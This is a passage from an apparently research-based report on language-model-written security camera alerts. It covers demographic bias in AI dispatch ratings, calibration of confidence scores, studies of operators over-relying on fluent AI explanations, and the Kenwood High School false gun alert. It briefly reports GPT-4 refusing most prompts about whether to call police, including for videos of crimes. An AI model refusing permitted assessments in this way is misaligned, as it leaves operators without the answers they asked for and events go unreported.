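In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, the closest recent test, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave written emergency calls to 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to assign each call one of five priority levels. Each of the 15 calls had two versions that differed only in a detail about someone's race, sex or religious appearance. For six violent incidents in progress, changing that detail moved the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level. For nine less clear incidents, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, the change was 0.21 of a level, about 14 times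 as much.

The shifts went in both directions. Islamic dress or a Muslim name led the models to rate an abandoned backpack in a subway station as more urgent, by 0.39 of a level in English, but a man loitering near a monument as less urgent, by 0.23. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating of the loitering case by 1.67 levels. When a caller described the man following her as Black, the average priority fell by 0.22. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have dampened reactions to race more than to religious dress, but they could not test this. The average shift was eight times as large in DeepSeek V3.2, the most affected model, as in Llama 4 Maverick, the least affected.

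With only fifteen calls, some of these results may depend on the wording of a single transcript. Still, most security alerts concern people who stand, wait or carry things, so they belong with the unclear incidents. The text format is also relevant, because a pipeline that passes a written description to a second model for a threat rating works in much the same way. The role that a prompt assigns to a model can also affect its rating. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) reports that some models changed their rating of the same street picture between safe and unsafe when the prompt gave them a different ethnic identity.

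A site can limit the model to describing what happened and use a written rule to choose the response, for example "if a person is inside the fence between 22:00 and 06:00, send the patrol". The rule gives the same response to equivalent descriptions, and the owner can read it, change it and find out why it went wrong. It can't correct a biased description, and it will sometimes send a patrol when the person is a cleaner.

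### How a detector's doubt disappears

Operators also need to know how likely an alert is to be right. In the FH Joanneum prototype, the language model never receives the detector's score. One of the sample alerts from Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues, "A backpack has appeared in the monitored area," could therefore come from a score of 0.26, barely above the threshold, or from one of 0.95.

The prototype reports an object in the first frame where its score passes the threshold, which makes doubtful scores more likely. When an object comes into view gradually, the detector's confidence will often be lowest in that frame. A second later, the score may have risen to 0.9, or the supposed backpack may have turned out to be a shadow, but the alert is already in the queue.

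Detector scores are useful as probabilities only if someone has measured their calibration by checking them against outcomes. A score of 0.26 for a backpack does not by itself mean there is a 26% chance that one is present.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its statements are right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80% of the alerts with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

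ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the share of answers in the group that are right and cₖ is their average confidence. Suppose a system writes 100 alerts. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

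Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help an operator spot errors. If a system attaches 90% to every alert and 90 out of 100 are right, its ECE is zero, but the operator can't tell which ten are wrong. Evaluations therefore also need to measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the AUC that researchers use for abnormal frames, applied to the model's own mistakes, and 50% is again no better than guessing.

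### Asking the model, or reading its probabilities

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its output, and the figure may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a vision-language model, trained to state its confidence more accurately, that repeatedly expresses doubt in its written reasoning and then gives high confidence to a wrong answer. One such model, VL-Calibration-8B, had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.081.

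Another source is the probability that the model assigned to each token (piece of text) as it wrote. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both sources for seven models on six collections of multiple-choice questions about images. The table shows results for two of the models on MMBench, a general quiz, and MMStar, a harder one.

| Model and quiz | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUC | Token probability: ECE | Token probability: AUC |
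|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.38 | 46% | 0.04 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 0.29 | 44% | 0.12 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.06 | 70% | 0.08 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.22 | 59% | 0.28 | 74% |

Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all seven models on both quizzes. On MMMU-Pro, the hardest question set, stated confidence did better for several open models, including Qwen. Neither measure is reliably better, and both get worse as questions get harder.

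Qwen must have given far too little confidence to many correct answers on MMBench, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.38. Dang and colleagues attribute this error to severe overconfidence, but their other figures imply that Qwen was right on about 88% of the questions, so its ECE would have been only 0.12 even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. One possible reason for the low confidence is that the team entered 50% whenever a model gave no number. Whatever the reason, the stated confidence of Qwen, a model many surveillance studies use, was no help in finding its mistakes.

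Darkness is a harder test, and outdoor cameras operate in it every night. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on four-option questions using 100 photographs of food, which he degraded in several ways. When he cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Its average stated confidence was still 87%, and the probability it assigned to its own words fell by less than 6 points.

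The title of Ferdous's paper overstates these results. On clean pictures, token probability had an AUC of 92% and stated confidence 49%, but the model made only one mistake in 100, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer. Only severe darkness produced many mistakes, and there the AUCs were 62% and 68% respectively, with neither signal clearly better. Ferdous advises against trusting either one in very low light.

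Token probabilities are also easier to interpret for a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter, than for a sentence. In "a man is pulling at a car door", the model may give "man" a low probability because "person" would fit equally well. The low probability then reflects doubt about the wording rather than the scene. A developer can avoid this by turning each claim into a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of "yes". Short questions can also expose invented details. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a VLM included a dining table in a long description of a living room, then answered "No" when asked whether the picture contained one.

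### Why agreement is not accuracy

A third method is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, explain that this can fail because agreement measures only how concentrated the model's answers are, and the most frequent answer may be wrong.

A model can repeat a wrong answer more consistently than a right one. Suppose it judges a reflection in a glass door ten times and reports a person nine times. It then judges a courier ten times and answers "courier" five times, "neighbour" three times and "resident" twice. A system that used agreement between answers as its confidence score would send the false report of a person with 90% confidence and the correct report of a courier with 50%.

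Agreement across repeated runs is useful evidence of a correct answer when a model's mistakes vary. If the wrong answers always split evenly between at least two alternatives, none can appear in more than half the runs, so agreement above 50% guarantees a correct result. But no level of agreement guarantees this if the model always makes the same mistake. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three older open models on charts, where a program can supply the exact answer. When the most common answer was wrong, the errors were concentrated enough to raise the median required agreement to between 67% and 75%, and about half of these cases would need an even higher threshold.

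Redrawing the same chart in eight styles gave better results than asking eight times about one version. The equivalent for a camera would be different frames, another crop or a second camera, since a new angle may remove the reflection that misled the model. In the chart tests, agreement across redrawn versions predicted correctness better than token probability did in two models and equally well in the third. But when the researchers trained a model on its own majority answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

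The Ring study shows that a model can respond consistently to the same video and still judge poorly when to call the police. Claude changed its type of response between runs on the same video only 5.4% of the time, but it recommended calling the police about as often for ordinary visits as for crimes. GPT-4 changed its type of response in 0.8% of cases and Gemini in 9.9%. The researchers had set all three models to vary little between runs, which partly explains their consistency.

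A model from a second company may not be an independent check. In its review of earlier work, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that confident errors recur across providers, and that methods based on consistency do worse than chance on errors a model repeats.

### Passing the score into the alert

The lost detector score is easy to restore. The program could add a field for it to the record, preferably holding the highest score over the next second or so, and write "possible backpack" when the score is below a fixed limit. This is safer than leaving the wording to the language model, which might describe a score of 0.3 as "possible" in one alert and leave the word out of the next.

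The confidence score still needs calibrating at the site. Staff could review a few hundred past detections and find, for example, that only 35 of 100 backpack detections with scores between 0.25 and 0.4 were correct. The alert could then show that about a third of similar detections had been correct, which is more useful than a raw 0.3. Staff would need separate counts for day and night, and new counts after any change to the camera or detector.

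A detector's confidence score applies only to the label it assigns. If an alert reads "a person is trying a car door", a score of 0.95 for "person" supports only the claim that a person is present. Readers will probably apply the score to the attempted theft as well if the alert displays "95%" beside the whole sentence, so each score should appear next to the claim it supports.

### Letting the model answer "cannot tell"

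A yes-or-no question, like a fixed field, needs a "cannot tell" option, or the model has to guess when the picture is unclear. Ferdous cites a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues tested three commercial models. The models that declined more questions about badly degraded images were better calibrated.

No published study seems to have measured how many events a security system would miss if its model could answer "cannot tell". The number would depend on what happens to the unclear clips. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 20 contain a real event. If the model must answer yes or no, it catches 16 events and raises 98 false alarms. If it can also answer "cannot tell", it does so for 150 clips, including 6 events that it would have caught and 2 that it would have missed, and it raises 60 fewer false alarms. The system then misses 10 events if nobody reviews the unclear clips,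 but only 2 if an operator reviews them and spots every event.

| Rule | Events that reach the operator | Messages | Share of messages with a real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 16 of 20 | 114 | 14% |
| Discard "cannot tell" | 10 of 20 | 48 | 21% |
| Send "cannot tell" to the operator | 18 of 20 | 198 | 9% |

If the system discards the unclear clips, precision improves but recall falls from 80% to 50%. If it forwards them, more events reach the operator, who also has 84 more messages to deal with. A site could also have the system examine more frames or another camera first, though this would cause a delay.

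In the Ring study, GPT-4 refused 85% of the police prompts about videos with a crime and 78% of those about videos without one. When it did answer about a crime video, it recommended calling the police 39% of the time, which was only 6% of all its responses to crime videos. These refusals probably came from OpenAI's safety restrictions and not from doubt about the picture, but a system that treats every non-answer as "no alert" would still miss those events.

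The third option also fails if the model doesn't use it when it should. Testers can include clips that a person can't resolve and count how often the model gives a definite answer anyway. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls this share the over-answer rate. Setting a minimum stated confidence is no substitute. When Dang and colleagues kept only GPT-4o's most confident answers on MMMU-Pro, about 81% of them were wrong, compared with 67% of all its answers.

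The system can detect darkness without relying on the model's judgement of itself. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs. A short program can measure each frame's brightness and noise. If a frame fails a limit set from test footage, the alert can state that something moved but the picture was too dark to identify it.

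## How operators respond to written alerts

Most errors in a written alert matter only if they affect what the operator does. An operator may believe a false sentence or ignore a true one, and almost nobody has measured how often either happens. No published trial seems to have given model-written alerts to professional camera operators and recorded what they did. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from people who took a computer's advice on drone-network alarms, photographs, school science questions and medical cases.

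User studies of vision-language models are scarce in general. In *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models*, Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) searched a year of research on trust in these models and kept 43 of 157 candidate papers. They name only two that properly examined how people and models work together. In one, people created images with a model's help, and in the other, researchers tested whether people would let a model estimate the calories in a dish from a photograph. Most of the rest tested the models alone, and some used a second model in place of a human user. This substitution saves money, but nobody knows whether a model reacts to an alert as a guard would six hours into a night shift.

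### Alerts and silence

An alert system can change what operators do when an alert arrives, and also how closely they watch the screens when none does. Human-factors researchers usually call acting on alerts "compliance" and relaxing during silence "reliance". (Studies of AI advice mostly use "reliance" for following the advice.)

A run of false alarms should make operators less willing to act on alerts, because each one is direct evidence that alerts can be wrong. If only 5% of alerts correspond to real events, an operator who dismisses every alert unopened will be right 95% of the time. Missed events should make operators watch more closely, but only if they find out about them. Operators may learn of a missed event from a broken window the next morning, or never, so a system that misses many events can still seem dependable.

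Suppose that 100 events happen in a year, the system catches 80, and a guard watching the screens spots 5 of the other 20. If the guard stops watching after months of quiet, those 5 go undetected. The guard may still respond perfectly to every alert, so a review of how staff handled alerts would not reveal the missed events.

Written alerts could plausibly make both problems worse. Operators may take longer to recognise a false alarm when it includes convincing details than when it is just "motion detected". Fluent alerts may also give operators the impression that the system understands the scene and would report anything important. The experiments described below can't test this second effect, because participants received advice on every case and never had to decide how closely to watch when there was no alert.

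### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of network-security alerts, recorded "decision reversals", in which participants changed their judgement after reading an explanation. A reversal can correct a mistake or create one, and researchers need to know both the person's initial judgement and the right answer to tell which happened.

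Two measures, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR), use this information. The drone study described below uses both, which come from a 2022 paper by Schemmer and colleagues.

- **Adopting correct advice (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Resisting wrong advice (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

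People under-rely on advice when they seldom switch to it in cases where it is correct, and over-rely on it when they often switch to it in cases where it is wrong. Neither measure includes cases where the person's initial judgement already matched the advice.

In an invented example, an operator makes a first judgement about each of 200 clips, reads the system's alert about it and then makes a final judgement. The operator is wrong at first and the alert is right in 40 cases, and the reverse is true in 20. The site tries short labels first and then written alerts, with the same number of each kind of case in both trials.

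| | Short labels | Written alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the operator reports, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Adopts correct advice | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mistakes corrected minus mistakes created | 16 − 6 = 10 | 26 − 14 = 12 |

With the written alerts, the operator's trust rises and the number of correct judgements increases by two. However, the operator also abandons 14 correct judgements after reading the written alerts, compared with 6 after seeing the labels. A manager who looked only at trust and the total number of correct judgements would miss this difference. If one of the 14 is a break-in that the alert described as gardening, that mistake matters more than two extra correct judgements about foxes.

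The gain also depends on how often the alerts are wrong. Suppose a foggy month doubles the cases in which the operator is right and the alert is wrong, from 20 to 40, and nothing else changes. With labels, the operator still makes a net gain of 4 correct judgements (16 minus 12), but with written alerts there is a net loss of 2 (26 minus 28).

### Conversation or dashboard

The experiment closest to security work concerned cyberattacks on drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs). It covered computer-network monitoring and involved no video. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) divided 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning into three equal groups. Everyone checked the same 20 alerts, each with a verdict from an automatic intrusion detector, which the team had chosen so that 14 verdicts were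 right and 6 were wrong. Some wrong verdicts had high confidence scores and some right ones had low scores, so participants couldn't rely on the score alone.

The control group received only the verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with charts showing which measurements influenced the verdict and how different values would have changed it. A third group could ask a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which ran the same analyses and explained the results in prose. The team recorded each person's judgement before and after they used the interface.

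| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations of either kind improved people's decisions but made them much less likely to defend a correct judgement against a wrong verdict. In the conversation group, people who had been right gave way to a wrong verdict nearly nine times out of ten. Their resistance was about 1.2 standard deviations below the control group's, a large effect. The conversation group scored barely above the 70% that a participant would have got by accepting every verdict without reading anything.

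The averages also imply how many verdicts each group rejected, if rejecting a wrong verdict always counted as a correct decision. The control group rejected about 1.8 of the 6 wrong verdicts and 3.4 of the 14 right ones. The dashboard group rejected just as many wrong verdicts but only 1 right one. The conversation group rejected only 1.2 wrong verdicts and about 1 right one. On this reading, the dashboard and the conversation both reduced needless objections, but the conversation also reduced the number of errors people caught.

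The difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the paper's title and abstract suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report only tests across all three groups, not one comparing just these two. With 19 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance. Each person's score for resisting wrong advice is also based on at most six alerts, and on fewer if the person misjudged some of them at first.

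The published significance tests are hard to reconcile with 57 participants. They use a statistic called H, which is larger when the groups' results differ more. The paper gives H as 38.3 for resisting wrong advice and 11.0 for adopting correct advice, but the averages and spreads in its table suggest values nearer 10 and 1.5. The analysis may have counted batches of alerts as separate people. With the lower values, the fall in resistance to wrong advice would still be statistically significant, but the rise in adopting correct advice would not.

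This barely showed in participants' own ratings. On average, they rated their trust at 4.23 with the conversation and 4.20 with the dashboard, and the usefulness of the explanations at 4.10 and 3.90. A company that compared the two designs with a satisfaction survey would probably choose the conversation.

The study's conditions were very different from those in a control room. The participants were not security staff, they reviewed past incidents instead of handling live ones, and they requested explanations, whereas operators receive written alerts without asking. The comparison between inspecting evidence directly and reading a fluent summary of it is the part most applicable to control rooms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that prose makes advice easier to accept and uncertainty easier to overlook. This explanation fits their results, although they didn't test it separately.

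### Judging a picture from its description

An operator who acts on an alert without opening the clip has to judge the description without seeing the event. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested people in a similar position. Participants read a question about a photograph and a vision-language model's answer and explanation, but never saw the photograph. They then marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

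In one example, the model had to identify the time of day in a photograph. It answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and the position of the shadows, but the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation did not include the time on the clock, an omission that a reader without the picture could easily miss.

The main test used 100 questions about everyday photographs, of which the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had answered 50 correctly. Thirty participants saw each version of the display, all native English speakers in the United States with university degrees. Each participant judged ten answers, five right and five wrong, without knowing the proportion. They earned ten cents for each correct judgement and lost ten for each mistake, and a timer kept them from answering before they had time to read.

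The team added two scores, visual fidelity and contrastiveness, to help people spot bad explanations. To measure visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture ("Is there a clock on the building?") and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The best display showed the product of the two scores as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct. Another display showed random numbers in the same format.

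| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer | Unsure | Accuracy when not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 61% | 14% | 9% | 59% |
| Explanation and random score | 51% | 18% | 14% | 60% |
| Explanation and visual fidelity as a number | 59% | 10% | 7% | 63% |
| Explanation and visual fidelity in words | 45% | 11% | 10% | 69% |
| Explanation and combined score | 45% | 9% | 9% | 70% |

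With only an explanation, people believed 61% of the wrong answers. The combined score reduced this false acceptance by 15 percentage points and raised accuracy by 11. But even a random score reduced false acceptance by 10 points, so seeing any number, even a meaningless one, seems to make some people more cautious. The random score also led people to reject more right answers, and their accuracy hardly changed, while the combined score led them to reject fewer. A vendor who reports only that a confidence display reduced false acceptance therefore hasn't shown that the scores mean anything.

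The most useful result for security alerts may be the one for visual fidelity shown in words. Instead of a score, people saw up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it hadn't. False acceptance fell from 59% with the score to 45% with the lists. An alert could use the same format, for example "Confirmed: a person beside the car. Not confirmed: a crowbar." But replacing the contrastiveness score with a list of other answers that the explanation would also support raised the share of right answers that people rejected from 9% to 16%.

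In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues revealed the information in stages. Averaged over seven versions with the same kind of photograph, 71% of responses were "unsure" when people had only the model's answer, and 24% were "unsure" after they read the explanation. Among people who gave a verdict, accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%. The explanation therefore made people much more willing to judge but hardly more accurate, so correct and wrong verdicts both became more common. A score shown at the last stage cut "unsure" responses to 7% and raised accuracy to 63%, but only that stage carried a bonus, which may have encouraged people to give a verdict.

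Participants could not see the picture, so this experiment fairly represents an operator who reads an alert without looking at the footage. Otherwise it was very different from work in a control room, because participants answered general questions about still photographs and had no familiar camera and no patrol to send. The AI model also dates from 2023. A better one would give fewer wrong answers, though those might be more persuasive.

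### When trust is too high or too low

Operators also judge each new alert in light of their experience with earlier ones. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured how trust changes over a series of decisions and whether a system can compensate for those changes. They had laypeople answer two-option science questions and doctors diagnose written cases from four options. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They next learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

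Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, so the team could set its accuracy. The version with well-calibrated confidence was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident version was right 64% of the time. Without help, the laypeople got 67% right and the doctors 74%. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust correlated with the rate of switching to the AI's answer at 0.80 to 0.95, but those figures compare averages at each level of trust, so trust would predict any single decision much less well.

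This is also the best evidence here on how false alarms might affect operators, although the experiment contained no alarms. A simple estimate that rose after each correct AI answer and fell after each wrong one correlated at 0.43 with the trust people reported. If operators behave similarly, a run of false alarms will lower their trust, and they will then dismiss more real alerts. The correlation is only moderate, so two operators who see the same run of false alarms may still differ considerably in trust.

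The team then adapted the display to each person's last trust rating. When it was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer, and people rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often, depending on the task. When it was above 8, the AI added a reason why its answer might be wrong, and people accepted wrong advice 10% to 23% less often. Accuracy when trust was low or high improved by 8% to 20%.

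The doctors' accuracy fell when every diagnosis came with supporting arguments, and constant warnings helped less than occasional ones. Warnings may similarly be less helpful to operators if an alert system adds "this may be inaccurate" to every message.

The team repeated the experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 30 laypeople in each condition. When trust was low, adapting the display reduced rejection of correct advice from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 42%. These rates cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the model.

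This would be hard to copy in a control room, because participants learned the right answer within seconds, while operators often never find out whether an alert they dismissed was real. The system also needed people to rate their trust after every decision, and a guard who handles 200 alerts a night is unlikely to do that. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record instead, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Asking for a rating once a shift might be practical, but nobody has tested whether that is often enough.

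### Remedies for over-reliance

Of the displays tested on people, He and colleagues' combined score has the clearest benefit because it reduced both kinds of mistake. People judged about equally well when the team presented the same numbers under different names. Calibration mattered more, accounting for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy between displays. Adding an uncalibrated percentage to alerts may do little more than make operators more cautious, as random numbers did.

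Such a score also adds work, because a second model has to check every detail against the picture before the alert goes out. Three experts reviewed a sample of 210 of these checks and found that 95% of the answers were correct. At that error rate, some invented details, such as a crowbar that isn't in the picture, will be listed as "confirmed".

Operators could instead watch the clip before reading the text, so that they form their own view before the description can influence it. However, none of these experiments compares the two orders. He and colleagues never let participants see the picture, and participants in the other two studies always made a first judgement before they received help. The drone results suggest that a first judgement offers limited protection, because participants abandoned theirs in most cases when the explained verdict was wrong. Video could give a better result,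 because seeing a stranger climb a fence may leave a stronger impression than radio measurements do. A site could test this by hiding the text on a random half of its alerts until the operator has watched the clip and recorded a judgement.

Showing the evidence next to the text is a weaker version of the same idea. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a research tool for intrusion alerts on computer networks, shows statistics from past alerts beside its explanation so that users can question it. The paper argues that this stops people from accepting the explanation passively. That seems too optimistic, since people using the drone dashboard also had plenty of evidence in front of them and still gave up 71% of their correct judgements when the detector was wrong. For a camera system, the equivalent is a still frame beside the written alert. An operator could quickly see from the frame that a reported bear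 was a raccoon, but could not tell whether someone was leaving a parcel or taking it.

A required check makes operators do something before they can act. Srinivasan and Thomason tested the simplest kind, a ten-second pause after the advice appeared, whenever a person's trust was above 8. The pause reduced over-reliance among laypeople answering science questions. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message shown before the advice when trust was low did not help. The pause probably worked because people had the advice in front of them and nothing else to do. Operators in a control room would have other alerts to open, and a ten-second pause on each of 200 alerts would take 33 minutes of a shift.

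Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a more demanding check in which operators have to match the AI's claim to a particular pattern in the data before they confirm it. For cameras, the system might ask the operator to click on the object that the alert mentions. This would make it hard to confirm an alert about a crowbar that isn't there. Operators should also have to click on the object before they dismiss an alert, so that someone who reads "person with garden tool" has to look at the tool, which may be a shotgun. To limit the extra work, a site could require the click only for alerts that mention a weapon or an object in someone's hand.

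### The case for written alerts

Despite over-reliance, written alerts could still be worth having if they help operators find real events sooner and avoid watching video needlessly. In the drone study, people made better decisions with either explained version than with the bare verdict, even though they resisted wrong verdicts less often. This can happen when detectors are right most of the time, because people gain more from correct advice than they lose by accepting wrong advice.

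A small workshop suggests how much an accurate description can convey. Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, had eight people at a Berlin university play a game in pairs. One partner read out a description of a short video of someone at home, and the other, blindfolded, answered questions about the video. The blindfolded partners correctly answered about 92% of questions about actions, 83% about the order of events and 50% about what the person would do next.

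These percentages are very rough because there were only four blindfolded players. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so the game shows what people can do with careful text, not with a model's mistakes. Players noticed that the choice of verb, such as "throwing" rather than "putting down", strongly affected their understanding. Good descriptions may therefore be enough for working out what happened, but much less so for predicting what a stranger at a door will do next, which operators often need to know.

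No one seems to have measured how much time written alerts save working operators. The saving of more than 85% claimed for VESSI doesn't show this, because no operators took part. Cavasin and colleagues themselves warn that continuous manual checking can erode the expected saving. Home reviewers describe alerts that helped them dismiss harmless passers-by, but nobody timed the reviewers.

How much time written alerts can save depends on whether operators use the text to skip clips or only to decide which to open first. Suppose a shift brings 200 alerts, reading one takes 4 seconds and watching a clip takes 20. Watching every clip takes 67 minutes. If operators read all the alerts and skip the clips for 150 of them, the total falls to 30 minutes, but they can then notice a real event among those 150 only from its written description.

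Operators who use the text only to decide which clips to watch first save no viewing time, but they may reach serious events sooner. With ten clips waiting, an event at a random place in the queue waits 90 seconds on average before anyone opens it. A good description could put it first, and a bad one could put it last, where it would wait three minutes but someone would still watch it. A site that doesn't yet know how often its descriptions are wrong could start with ordering and let operators skip clips only after checking a large sample of the alerts they would have skipped.

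## Human review and police response after an alert

The best-documented consequences of mistaken camera alerts come from American schools that use software to look for guns in camera images. These systems are image detectors that don't write descriptions, so their error rates don't apply to alerts written by language models. The review process is similar, however. A program flags something, one or more people check it, and somebody decides whether to send the police.

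### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos. Gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, monitoring the school's cameras flagged what he was holding as a possible firearm. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the picture and forwarded it.

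The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
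| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The police were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four boys. The officers handcuffed and searched them and found no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the alert was cancelled after the search, but according to the district's timeline, staff cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived.

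The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text that announced the cancellation. She noticed this text only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had cleared the grounds.

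Under the district's rules, only its safety department validates or cancels alerts, and principals receive them "for awareness purposes". But the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then corrected the statement a few days later, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. If the spokesperson was unsure of the procedure, some principals probably were too. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

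The principal's doubts may also not have reached the police. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account of another outlet's report, reports that she told the resource officer the object might not be a weapon. If that is right, her doubt was left out when the alert was passed on, much as the FH Joanneum prototype leaves out its detector's score.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. The software looks for objects and takes no account of race, but only a count of false alarms by racial group could show whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students. The finding about the software can't settle that question,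 because a person made the decision.

### Omnilert's account and the lawsuit

Omnilert told the Banner in 2025 that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think it was one. Allen, whom police showed the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the mistake was. The school's reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes, though they also had a short video, which may have helped. Omnilert said in a statement to CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

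The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its police and school authorities, and several officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the suit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. The alleged override conflicts with the inspector general's account, in which the principal hadn't noticed the cancellation.

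Omnilert apologised for what the students went through. It said that everyone who received the alert had also received the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes one of the students' lawyers, who argues that people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That is only partly true of Kenwood, where three people used their own judgement correctly but the decision never reached the officers.

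The lawsuit also claims that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives more specific figures from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the company's software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all were mistakes.

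A lawyer for the students says the county has 12 false alarms a day. If he means alerts forwarded to the schools, Omnilert's staff, who pass on 4% of flagged objects, must have been checking about 300 a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so 12 a day is about one false alarm per camera every two years. That rate is far lower than any vision-language model in earlier sections achieved on test footage, but one of those alarms still led to armed police handcuffing four teenagers.

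### A clarinet and an undetected gun

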